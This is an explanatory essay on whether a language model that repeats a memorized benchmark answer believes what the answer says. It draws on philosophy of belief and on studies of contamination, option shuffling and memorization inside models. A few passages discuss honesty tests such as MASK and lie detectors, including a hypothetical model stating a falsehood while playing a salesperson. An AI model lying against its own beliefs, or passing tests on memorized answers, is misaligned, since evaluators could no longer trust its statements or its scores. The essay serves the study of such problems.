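# Does repeating a memorized answer express a belief in what the answer says?

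## The question and the ideas it depends on

Large language models are the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and developers commonly test them with multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model is asked "Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature?", with the options (A) zinc, (B) mercury, (C) tin and (D) nickel, and it outputs "B". The letter is correct, but the model may have memorized it along with the question from its training text. It could then output "B" without having any view about mercury.

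When a language model repeats a memorized answer that mercury is liquid at room temperature, does it express a belief that this is so? The answer depends partly on what training leaves behind in a model and how that leads to an output, which machine learning studies. It also depends on what a belief is, which philosophers debated long before language models existed. An answer string is the characters a model outputs as its answer, considered apart from what they mean. Examples are "B", "7" and the whole sentence "Mercury is liquid at room temperature."

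### How a language model produces an answer

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.

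These probabilities come from a neural network, which is made of many simple computing units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the main stage of training, the network processes billions of tokens of text, most of it from the web, and predicts each token in turn. After a poor prediction, the training procedure changes the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This correction has the same form whether the token completes a fact about chemistry, a line of a song or an entry in an answer key. After pretraining, developers train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses.

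When a user types a question, the software splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. The network processes these lists and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this until the model generates a token that marks the end of the response. A single pass may be enough to answer the question about metals, since "B" is one token.

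Jurafsky and Martin explain that a likely continuation can be a correct answer because models have trained on a great many questions followed by their answers. Given "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?", a good model makes "Charles" probable, and once "Charles" is in the text, "Darwin" becomes probable too. The model need not have trained on that exact question. It has probably trained on other questions about authorship and on many pages about Darwin, and it can generalize from them. So a model could produce a correct "B" in at least two ways. It may have stored this question with its letter, or it may have drawn on a large amount of other text about mercury and matched the result to the options. Either way, it gives one token a high probability, and the output looks the same.

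Jurafsky and Martin freely use the word "knowledge" for what models gain in pretraining, but they warn that words such as "understand" and "intend" can mislead when people apply them to models. They ask readers to treat such language as convenient shorthand. The question here is whether "believe" can be more than shorthand when applied to a model that repeats a stored answer.

### Memorization, contamination and the score

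A memorized answer is a string that a model produces because, during training, it stored that string paired with a particular question text. If the model could also reach the answer in another way, the answer counts as memorized only if the stored pairing caused the output.

Memorized answers are a practical problem for people who run benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models. One of the best known is MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 areas, including medicine, law and mathematics. Many benchmarks are on the web, and developers train models on text from the web, so test questions and their answers easily end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that contamination makes it hard to distinguish generalization from memorization.

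Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, searched the web for questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found 45% of their MMLU sample there, word for word or nearly so. They did not count pages that contained only the relevant fact, since such pages could not lead a model to memorize the exact item. The distinction is useful because a page stating that mercury is liquid at room temperature may teach a model something about mercury, while a page of flashcards may teach it that this question goes with "B". Ten models averaged 85% accuracy on the MMLU questions found online and 75% on the rest. The gap fits memorization but does not establish it, because the questions that people copy onto study sites may also be easier or more standard. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, accuracy was one to five points lower on the questions found online.

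Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored close to the level of uncontaminated ones. At around a hundred copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and therefore the correct answers, scores fell back to the uncontaminated level, which was practically zero. Changing the numbers and keeping the wording had the same effect. The models' gains from contamination therefore depended on the exact text of the problems.

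They were tiny models, however, with at most 344 million weights, and they could solve almost none of the problems without the copies, so their correct answers could only have come from memory. A large current model often has both the stored text and some ability to answer without it, so rewording the questions tends to remove only some of its accuracy. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports this pattern for most of six models on MMLU questions, with average losses of 20 percentage points in law and in ethics when the questions referred to their subject only indirectly. Part of that loss may be due to harder wording.

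The accuracy score cannot separate these cases. To compute it, testers count the outputs that match the answers people have marked as correct. In some multiple-choice tests, the model does not have to write anything. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that it typically passes if it gives the correct choice a higher probability than the few incorrect ones. According to Balepur and colleagues, such questions should measure whether the test-taker can understand a question, recall facts and work out which choice is right. A "B" earns one point whether it comes from all of this, a stored pair or a lucky guess.

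### Sentence, proposition and attitude

Asking whether the model believes "what the answer says" requires separating the answer from what it says. The English sentence "Snow is white" and the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" use different words but mean the same thing. Philosophers call this shared meaning a proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions*, propositions are what people can share when they believe or doubt the same thing. They are also what is primarily true or false, and a sentence is true only because the proposition it encodes is true.

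The same separation applies to belief. An English speaker and a German speaker can both believe that the earth is round, though they would put the belief into different words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) uses this case to show that what they believe is a proposition and not a sentence. Likewise, someone who believes that mercury is liquid at room temperature believes a proposition, and could in principle still believe it after forgetting every English sentence about mercury.

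According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers regard belief as a propositional attitude, a relation to a proposition that consists, roughly, in taking it to be true. People can have different attitudes toward the same proposition. One person may hope that there is intelligent life around Alpha Centauri, while another doubts it and a third believes it. Belief in this sense does not require conscious reflection. People believe that they have heads, for example, though they seldom think about it. Nor does it imply hesitation, as "I believe so" often does in ordinary speech.

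Philosophers disagree about what propositions are, and the disagreement matters for answers such as "7". On one view, a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true. True mathematical statements are true in all possible situations, so they would all express the same proposition, and anyone who believed that 1 + 1 = 2 would also believe that there is no greatest natural number. A model that acquired one true mathematical belief would then have all of them. Many philosophers prefer to think that propositions have parts, which correspond to the parts of a sentence. On this view the two beliefs are different, which fits the question about memorized answers much better.

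The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same scheme to AI systems. He argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" occur both in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is not enough either, since a system might represent a war as something that has happened, as a goal or as a supposition. Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes from those that are available but not in use, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, the active ones would be in the changing activity of the units and the inactive ones in the weights. A memorized answer is also stored in the weights between uses, but so is everything else a model has learned, so being stored there does not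 make it a belief.

The encyclopedia's article on belief describes Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for some days, and then mentions it to a daughter when a video about molluscs brings it back. On a widely held view, Kai has stored a representation of a fact, and a cue retrieves it and it helps to cause what Kai says. A memorized "B" is also stored and then produced in response to a cue, but what is stored may differ. Kai can also use the representation to reason about snails and can phrase it differently in other conversations, whereas a stored link between a question's text and a letter may have no use except to produce that letter after that text.

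### Four questions in one

The title question therefore contains several others, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

- Which proposition does the answer string encode? A string encodes a proposition when the public language, together with the question asked, assigns that proposition to it. "B" has no connection with mercury until someone supplies the question and its options.
- What has the model stored? It might be the pairing of one text with one letter, or information about mercury that is available for other tasks, or both.
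- Does storing this amount to believing the proposition? Here the theories of belief disagree, some looking at what a thinker represents and others at how it is disposed to behave.
- Does the belief produce the output? An output expresses a belief when it encodes the believed proposition and the model produces it because of that belief.

Whether an answer is true, whether the person giving it believes it, and whether that belief produced it are separate questions. A pupil who copies "B", the correct answer to a question about mercury, from a neighbour's sheet may have no opinion on the subject. A chemist who once glanced at the answer key believes that mercury is liquid at room temperature, but if the chemist writes "B" purely from memory of the key, that belief plays no part in producing the answer. A large model could be in the chemist's position on thousands of benchmark questions, and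 in that case it would be a mistake to infer from its memorized answers that it lacks the corresponding beliefs.

Whether a model knows an answer is a separate question from whether it believes it. A belief can be false, or true only by luck, so philosophers usually require more for knowledge than for belief. Some also doubt that knowledge requires belief. If they are right, a model could know an answer without believing it.

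### Why it matters for judging honesty

Anyone who wants to know whether a model is honest needs to know what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the speaker believes it. In the paper's formal definition, an honest answer gives the most probable value according to the agent's model of the world. A mistaken agent can therefore be honest, and an agent can state a truth dishonestly if it believes the opposite.

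A test of honesty has to establish what a model believes. MASK, a benchmark of more than 1,500 examples, first elicits a model's beliefs and then checks whether the model contradicts them under pressure to lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one MASK category as covering widely documented facts that the model picked up in pretraining. The web also has the most ready-made questions and answers about such facts. Suppose that a model answers "mercury" when asked neutrally which metal is liquid at room temperature, and later, in the role of a salesperson, states that mercury is solid at room temperature. The later statement looks like a lie if the neutral answer expressed a belief. But if that answer was only a stored string, the model may have had no belief to contradict, and the false statement would be an error or merely a continuation of the role.

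*Did you lie?* (2026), which evaluates lie detectors for language models, notes that distinguishing a lie from an error requires establishing that the model believes a proposition, which is difficult because different states of belief may lead to the same behaviour. It lists several kinds of evidence of belief and treats none of them as sufficient alone.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well, which was not necessarily true of early models. It leaves open whether the models really have beliefs. Given this result, it is reasonable to expect that a capable model's answer about mercury will usually agree with the rest of its behaviour. The result gives much less assurance about a single answer of "B" to a question the model may have memorized along with its answer.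 A model might have memorized a wrong letter from a faulty answer key while treating mercury as a liquid everywhere else. A tester who relied on the letter would then credit the model with a false belief that nothing else in its behaviour supports.

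## What a letter or a number says as an answer

When a tester reads the answer "B" as a claim about mercury, almost all of that claim comes from the question. Short answers in ordinary conversation work similarly, and linguists have described in some detail how a question lets a single word express a complete claim.

### How a question completes a short answer

Suppose someone asks who read the German novel *Die Kinder der Finsternis*, and the reply is "Mary". A name alone is neither true nor false, but here it conveys that Mary read the novel. *For a Structured Meaning Account of Questions and Answers* (Krifka 2001) explains this by treating the meaning of a question as a function, a rule that returns one output for each input. The function for this question takes a person and returns the proposition that this person read the novel, so for Mary it returns the proposition that Mary read it.

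Krifka pairs the function with a set of permitted inputs, which in this case are people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* calls the function the question's background and the set its restriction. For a yes-or-no question, the permitted inputs are the meanings of "yes" and "no". "Yes" leaves the proposition in the question as it is, and "no" negates it. "Yes" can therefore encode any proposition that someone can put as a question.

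Numbers work much like names. The answer "7" encodes the proposition that a week has seven days when the question is "How many days are there in a week?", and the proposition that 3 + 4 = 7 when the question is "What is 3 + 4?" The numeral stands for the number seven both times, and the question supplies the rest of the proposition. This is why a memorized answer to a mathematics problem can become false if the numbers in the problem change.

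Linguists disagree about the grammar of short answers. Merchant (2004), in *Fragments and Ellipsis*, proposes that a short answer is a full sentence with most of its words unspoken, so that "Mary" is the audible part of "Mary read *Die Kinder der Finsternis*". Theorists also disagree about what counts as an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most would not count the bare name "Jimmy Carter" as an answer to "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?", because they reserve the term for things that are true or false. On all of these accounts, a listener who heard the question takes away the same proposition, and a listener who missed it could not work out that proposition from the name alone.

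### The option list as a function

A multiple-choice question resembles "Do you want tea or coffee?" On Krifka's analysis, that question has a function from drinks to propositions about what the listener wants, and it lists the permitted inputs, tea and coffee. The question about metals likewise has a function from metals to propositions, with zinc, mercury, tin and nickel as the inputs, so the answer "mercury" works the same way as "tea".

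The answer "B" takes one more step to interpret, because the letter must first be matched to a metal in the option list. Combining that metal with the question then gives a proposition. These two steps define a function f from letters to propositions. In the original item, f(B) is the proposition that mercury is liquid at room temperature. A letter that is not on the list, such as "E", encodes no proposition.

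Option shuffling means putting the same options in a different order, so that the correct content sits under another letter. It replaces f with a different function:

| Answer string | What it encodes with the original list | What it encodes after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | Zinc is liquid at room temperature | Mercury is liquid at room temperature |
| "B" | Mercury is liquid at room temperature | Nickel is liquid at room temperature |
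| "C" | Tin is liquid at room temperature | Zinc is liquid at room temperature |
| "D" | Nickel is liquid at room temperature | Tin is liquid at room temperature |

The string "B" is the same in both columns, but after the options are shuffled it stands for a false claim about nickel. The claim about mercury is now expressed by "A".

The example also shows why a function is useful here. An older theory identifies the meaning of a question with the set of its possible full answers. For the item about metals, that set contains four propositions, and shuffling the options does not change it because a set has no order. The set alone cannot explain why "B" was right before and is wrong now.

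### How models connect letters with content

A model that answers by content has to choose an option and then output its letter. Researchers call the second task symbol binding. A model can succeed at the first task and fail at the second, as Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues found in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023). The version with 7 billion weights scored 26% on MMLU, about the level of guessing, when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, and 32% when they compared the probabilities of the option texts. The version with 70 billion weights scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. The smaller model apparently had some relevant information that it could not express as a letter, so a wrong letter can mislead a tester as easily as a right one.

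Lieberum and colleagues looked for the parts of the larger model that produce the letter. They found several attention heads (components that carry information from one place in the text to another) that copied the correct option's letter to the output. These heads seemed to locate the letter partly by its position in the list. When the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, this explained only part of what the heads did.

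*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separated symbol binding from knowledge with a deliberately easy task. The text states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Every model named the colour correctly when it could answer in words, so any errors with letters came from the format. To find where the letter arises, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on two versions of an item with the correct colour in different places, copied internal activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the output letter changed. One to three layers in the middle of the network were decisive. With unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, two of the models at first favoured A to D internally and switched to the listed letters only in later layers.

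In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) also look at earlier points in the text. They tested two fairly small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, on 2,365 school science questions and on a version of the colour task. In their version, the only fact given is "This object is white", so stored facts about bananas or corn cannot help. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activity, to identify the winning option. Then they changed which letter belonged to which option and left the option texts in place.

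Just after the last option, the probes could still identify the winning option's position in the list but not its new letter. Close to the output, it was the other way round. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option and only later find its letter. One would expect this if the answer goes through f.

In the patching experiment, replacing the activity that these probes read just after the last option hardly changed the output letter. The same replacement at the last token before the answer had a strong effect. The probes can detect a choice early, but the experiment does not establish that this early choice controls the answer, and the probes may be picking up a by-product of the real process. They also identify only something like "the second option", which is much less than a thought about mercury.

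A model that had memorized the letter of the answer would not need to choose between the options. Wong and colleagues did not analyze memorized items separately, so it is an open question whether the early signal is weaker or absent on those items.

### Whether a stored letter makes the claim

Whatever produces the string "B", the string encodes f(B). This would be so even if someone had picked the letter by throwing a die. A benchmark question, however, belongs to a type that the philosopher John Searle called exam questions, in which the person asking wants the other to display knowledge. The tester already knows that mercury is liquid at room temperature, and wants to find out whether the model says so too. There is an argument that a memorized letter does not:

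1. An output of "B" says f(B) on the model's part only if the output depends on f.
2. A letter that the model stored with the question text does not depend on f.
3. So a stored letter does not say f(B) on the model's part.

To depend on f, the output has to follow the content, so that the model would have output "D" if the list had put mercury under D. A model might instead have stored "B" with the whole text of the item, including the options in their original order, and output letters more or less at random once the order changes. Its output would then be sensitive to the list, but that is not enough, because the letter would not reliably be the one assigned to mercury.

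One objection to the first premise is that the letter got its meaning from the original list and has kept it. Someone who has forgotten what the letters in "DNA" stand for can still say that DNA carries genes. Similarly, the question writer put mercury under B, the answer key gave "B" for that reason, and the model learned from the key. If the writer had put mercury under C, the model would have stored "C". On this view, the stored letter does depend on an option list, but that list is the original one.

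That dependence is real, but it comes from the people who wrote the question and the key. A photocopy of the key depends on the original list in the same way, and nobody thinks the photocopier makes a claim about mercury. The person who says "DNA" can also use the abbreviation to answer questions about DNA or to recognize the topic in an unfamiliar sentence. The letter "B" has no comparable use outside its list, because it goes with mercury in one item and with something unrelated in the next.

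Some memorized letters may still be like abbreviations. A pupil might write "B" on the shuffled sheet because that was last year's answer, and be able to say that B was mercury then. The letter now encodes a falsehood about nickel, but it would be fair to say that the pupil meant mercury. A model would be in a similar position if it had stored the old options with the letter and could identify which one "B" stood for.

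The first premise should therefore allow for such cases by requiring that the output depend either on f or on an earlier list that the model itself still connects with the letter. A letter stored with only the question text fails even this weaker condition, so the argument holds for that case. The argument does not cover a letter stored together with its list, or a stored sentence such as "Mercury is liquid at room temperature", which needs no option list to encode a proposition.

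### What shuffling can measure

Because a stored letter stays put when the content moves, testers can use option shuffling to estimate how many such letters a score contains. Let s be the share of questions that a model answers with a stored correct letter, and let a be its accuracy on the rest. Its score on the original test is

s + (1 − s)a.

Now the tester puts the four options of every question into a random order. On average, the correct option ends up under its old letter in a quarter of the questions, so the stored letters earn s/4 where they used to earn s. If nothing else changes, the new score is

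s/4 + (1 − s)a.

With s = 0.2 and a = 0.6, the score falls from 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68 to 0.05 + 0.48 = 0.53. The loss is three quarters of s whatever the value of a, so the tester can find s by multiplying the loss by 4/3.

This calculation assumes that the model keeps outputting the old letter. The model may instead fail to recognize the altered item and answer it by content, with the same 0.6 accuracy as elsewhere. The score would then be 0.6 and the loss only 0.08. The tester would then estimate s at about 0.11, roughly half its true value.

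It also assumes that the order of the options makes no difference to the other questions, but it often does. *Prism-1* (2026) reports that when the options stayed in place and only their letters changed, Qwen3-8B changed its answer to 14.0% of questions and Gemma 4 12B to 9.1%. After further training on questions in random order, the figures fell to 3.8% and 5.4%. Some of these changes turn wrong answers into right ones, so they may cancel out in the overall score, but a tester cannot count on that.

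*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) found almost no loss in accuracy from shuffling. Models had to choose the right label for an image from a list, which was either in the dataset's original order or in one of three random orders. In 24 comparisons using models with public weights, accuracy in the original order minus average accuracy in the shuffled orders ranged from −0.9 to +1.3 percentage points, with a mean of +0.05. The loss should be at least half of s for any number of options, so on the assumptions above, a mean loss of 0.05 points would put s at no more than 0.1%.

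We can infer little from this about benchmarks such as MMLU, though, because study sites copy MMLU questions together with their lettered answers. Few web pages are likely to pair one of these images with a letter from the dataset's list.

Although the scores in *Seeing Is Locating* stayed steady, many individual answers also changed across the random orders. Models specially trained for such decisions answered consistently for 66% to 80% of the images, and the underlying models without that training for only 55% to 57%. Many answers therefore failed to follow the content, even though the scores showed no sign of memorized letters. This is a problem for the argument about f if it requires perfect dependence, because it would then rule out many answers that were not memorized. It seems better to treat dependence as a matter of degree, since an answer that usually follows the content is still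 very different from a letter that never does.

Large losses are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, fell from 77.3% to 38.5% when the researchers shuffled the options of medical questions. The model chose the same content in both orders only 39.3% of the time. By the formula, stored letters would account for about half of its original answers. But a strong preference for certain positions could also explain part of the loss, and the paper refers to sensitivity to position. The study used 200 questions from each of three benchmarks and tried only one new order per question. Relying on such a large drop would be unwise until someone repeats the test.

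*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) shows the cause more clearly. It searched for alternative ways of running a model's layers that would produce the correct answer to a given question. Many of the solutions stopped working when the answer options were reshuffled, because the search had found a route to the correct letter rather than to the content. Reshuffling the options in every question hardly changed the unmodified model's overall accuracy.

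The order of the options can also provide evidence of memorization, even without an answer from the model. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a method that compares the probabilities a model gives to the same item with its options in different orders. Four options allow 24 orders, and if the published order is the most probable, the model may have memorized the item. In that case it would have memorized the text of the question and its options, but it may still choose its answer based on what the options say.

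### When the model has stored the words of the option

Shuffling the options cannot detect a model that has stored the text of the correct one. If a model has stored the word "mercury" with the question, it can find that word in the list and output the letter next to it. Its score does not fall, and its output depends on f, since the letter changes whenever "mercury" moves. Dependence on f is necessary for the letter to make the claim, but it is not sufficient, because the model may only have matched one string to another.

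In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) planted both kinds of memory in a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, using 100 science questions from the ARC benchmark. They scored the model without showing it a list of options, by checking which option's text was the most probable continuation of the question. In the first run, the training examples gave the answer as a letter. Accuracy on these questions fell by 18 points, and on 68% of them the model picked the text of the option that had been listed first. It had learned to prefer a position in the list, which did not help it pick the correct text.

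In the second run, the examples gave the text of the correct option. The model then answered all 100 questions correctly, and 98 of them when the researchers reworded the question but kept the options. The scoring involved no list of options, so shuffling could not have lowered these scores. In a follow-up, the researchers also reworded the options for the 93 questions that allowed it. Accuracy on those questions was 60%, compared with 38% before the training, so much of the gain, but not all of it, depended on the exact wording.

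Another way to test whether a model has stored the text of the correct option is to remove that text. *None of the Others* (2025) replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which becomes the right choice. The item about metals would offer zinc, tin, nickel and "None of the other answers", so the model could not match the word "mercury". The paper argues that the model must now reject each remaining option. The change also makes the test harder for a model that answers by content, so a lower score does not prove that the original answer came from memory. A high score does not rule out memory either, because a model that had stored "mercury" could choose "None of the other answers" because that word is missing, without any information about whether zinc, tin or nickel is liquid.

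## What a model has stored when it has memorized an answer

Opoku and Banahene trained one version of a small model on letters and another on the text of the correct options, and the two behaved quite differently. We therefore need to know what a model has stored as well as whether it has memorized an answer.

### Four kinds of stored answer

For the question about the liquid metal, a model could have stored any of the following:

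- **A bare letter or number.** The wording of the question leads to "B", and nothing in the model connects this "B" with mercury.
- **A whole passage.** The model has stored the question, perhaps some working, and the answer as one stretch of text, in which each part leads to the next.
- **The text of the correct option.** The wording of the question leads to the word "mercury".
- **A fact that the model can retrieve from many wordings.** The model can produce the information that mercury is liquid at room temperature in response to this question, to a differently worded one, or to a question about old thermometers.

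A model can have several of these at once for the same question. Taken separately, they predict different behaviour:

| What the model has stored | When testers shuffle the options | When testers reword the question | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare letter or number | It outputs the old letter | It loses the answer | It has no other use for the answer |
| A whole passage | It recites the old letter or fails to recognize the item | It loses the answer unless enough of the old text remains | It can continue the question from its opening words |
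| The text of the correct option | It outputs the letter that now stands next to that text | It may keep the answer if the new wording is close to the old | It has trouble if the option's wording changes too |
| A fact retrievable from many wordings | It outputs the letter of the correct content | It keeps the answer | It answers related questions |

Web text contains material for all four. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built a search engine for very large text collections and used it to look for questions from 24 benchmarks. They counted a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared somewhere in a collection. They found that 27.7% of their MMLU sample was contaminated in DCLM-baseline, a collection of web text for training language models.

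They then had a language model sort the contaminated questions from all the benchmarks. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's format. For example, one web page gives an MMLU question about credit periods with its four options and then "Ans: A". Another 2.1% appeared with the answer in ordinary language, and 10.9% appeared without the answer. In a web crawl from early 2025, the corresponding shares were 58%, 6.2% and 30.2%.

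The form of a text does not show what a model learns from it. From a page that ends in "Ans: A", a model could store the letter, the whole passage, or the text of option A. The search also covered only copies of the questions, so it missed pages that state the same facts in other words.

### Finishing a problem from its first words

Whole memorized passages are the easiest to detect, because a model that has stored one can continue it when given the beginning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first part of each mathematics problem and counted how often they completed the problem word for word and how often their output contained the correct answer.

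MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

The low answer score for Llama3.1-8B means little, since it solved only 1.6% of the problems even when it had them in full. A version further trained to follow instructions is a better comparison. It solved 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, still far below Qwen's 53.6% on the shortened problems.

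Results on the AIME, an American mathematics competition with new problems every year, are similar, though the sample is small. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the thirty problems from 2024, whether the prompt contained each problem in full or only 40% of it. It solved five of the thirty problems from 2025 when the prompt contained the full text, but none when it contained 40% or 60%.

In one example, the prompt for Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the original question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then wrote out some working, counted the values and answered 7. This is correct because 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power exactly when n divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1 (2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24). Llama3.1-8B turned the same opening into a different question about divisors, made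 up five options and chose one.

Nobody could work out from those opening words that the problem is about 2²⁴, so Qwen must have stored the question, and the "7" is not just a number it has tied to a prompt. It is less clear that Qwen had also stored the 7. Once it had written out the question, it could have solved the problem like any other, and it solved 67.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given them in full.

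A rough calculation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B leaves the same uncertainty. If the model had recalled 54.6% of the problems and then solved them at its usual rate of 72.2%, it would have answered about 39% correctly. It actually answered 53.6% correctly. Stored answers could explain the difference, but so could a tendency to recall easier problems, or completions that reworded a problem without changing its meaning.

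In another example, the answer cannot have come from the working. The prompt asked how many triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) satisfy a condition, but broke off before stating it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B supplied both missing equations, wrote a program to go through the possible values, and gave "601" as the program's output. Nobody had run the program, which would have had to check more than 45,000 triples. The number 601 is correct, and memory is its most plausible source. This output looks like the earlier one, with a question, some working and a correct number, but only the earlier answer, 7, could have come from the working.

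Whether a model recites a passage also depends on the prompt's format. When Wu and colleagues put the shortened problems into the standard chat format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered only 20.2% of them correctly. Part of this drop has nothing to do with memory, since the model's accuracy on full problems also fell, from 72.2% to 50.6%. In the newer Qwen3 family, the base version of the 14-billion-weight model completed 43.6% of the problems exactly from their first 60%, while the version with further training completed only 7.4%. The further training probably made the model less likely to continue a fragment, and is unlikely to have erased most of the stored text. A model that fails this test may therefore still have the passage in its weights.

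### Training that brings out stored answers

Developers often improve a model's mathematics with reinforcement learning. The model generates solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Qwen2.5-Math improved on MATH-500 even when the program gave rewards at random or for wrong answers. Wu and colleagues attributed this to contamination, meaning that the model's training data had included test problems. On arithmetic problems they newly generated, only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

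Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the cause inside the model. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the text it is predicting. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T after a prompt X, it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

If the answer is a single token with a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If the probability rises to 0.9, the perplexity falls to about 1.1.

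When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with rewards for incorrect answers, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, both perplexities rose. Yan and colleagues conclude that the training strengthened a shortcut from the question to a memorized answer. The Qwen result fits a direct link between question and answer better than it fits reciting a whole passage, since a model that depended on reciting the text should not get worse at predicting it.

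To locate the shortcut, the researchers used activation patching from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the improvement carried over. The amount stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. From this and other measurements, they concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and that later layers adapt to the resulting signal. When they restored the original weights in the MLPs of layers 18 to 20, accuracy on the MATH-500 questions they counted as leaked fell from 98% to 86%. Doing the same in layers 21 and 22 lowered accuracy by 6 points.

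An MLP is a part of each layer that many researchers regard as the model's main store of facts. It contains thousands of units, and its output is the sum

k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + …,

where each w is a fixed list of numbers and each k, called a key, measures how strongly the current text activates that unit. Yan and colleagues picked ten units in a layer and multiplied their keys by a constant. In layer 18, weakening them lowered accuracy on contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. On a clean benchmark there was no systematic effect. The changes are small, and the researchers had chosen the units partly because their outputs favoured the tokens of the correct answer, so some push towards that answer is unsurprising.

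For one question with the answer 4, the researchers compared a run in which the model output "4" with one in which it output "3". Even in the failed run, the MLPs in layers 23 to 25 pushed towards "4", so a wrong output does not prove that the model has no stored answer.

All of this depends on which questions count as leaked. Yan and colleagues called a question leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before the spurious training and correctly afterwards. This definition can include questions that the model only learned to answer in the right format, and it excludes any that the model was already answering from memory. They applied the same label to questions from LiveMathBench, which they regard as free of contamination, so the label alone cannot establish contamination. They also report that the original model reached 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, which is hard to reconcile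 with the definition unless the model generated its answers differently between the tests.

In a later test, the researchers used a probe to select the questions on which the shortcut seemed to be active, and weakened fifty units in layer 19 for those questions only. The probe selected 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions and none from LiveMathBench or AIME 2025. The model lost 19 of its correct answers and kept the other 109. The experiments are good evidence that stored answers contribute to the improvement, but they do not establish that most of the individual answers came from memory.

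### Rewording the question

If a model has tied an answer to one wording of a question, it should be less likely to give that answer when the question is reworded. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested this with 100 MMLU questions from six subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each question, keeping the correct answer the same. One version was a paraphrase in entirely different words. The other referred to the main subject indirectly, as a question about Napoleon might call him "the emperor who lost at Waterloo".

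Average accuracy across six models was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The paraphrases are the better test of memory, because working out an indirect reference takes extra knowledge. On the paraphrases, Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 69.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 77.1% to 63.5%.

Some of the individual results are odd. GPT-4o improved from 58.8% to 67.7% on the paraphrases, perhaps because it had written them. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored only 29.2% on the originals, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A capable model should do much better, so the test may have mishandled its outputs. The average loss on the indirect versions is also 11.5 points when calculated from the paper's figures by subject, but 7.0 when calculated from its figures by model. The large losses in law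 and ethics are uncertain too, because each subject had only about seventeen questions.

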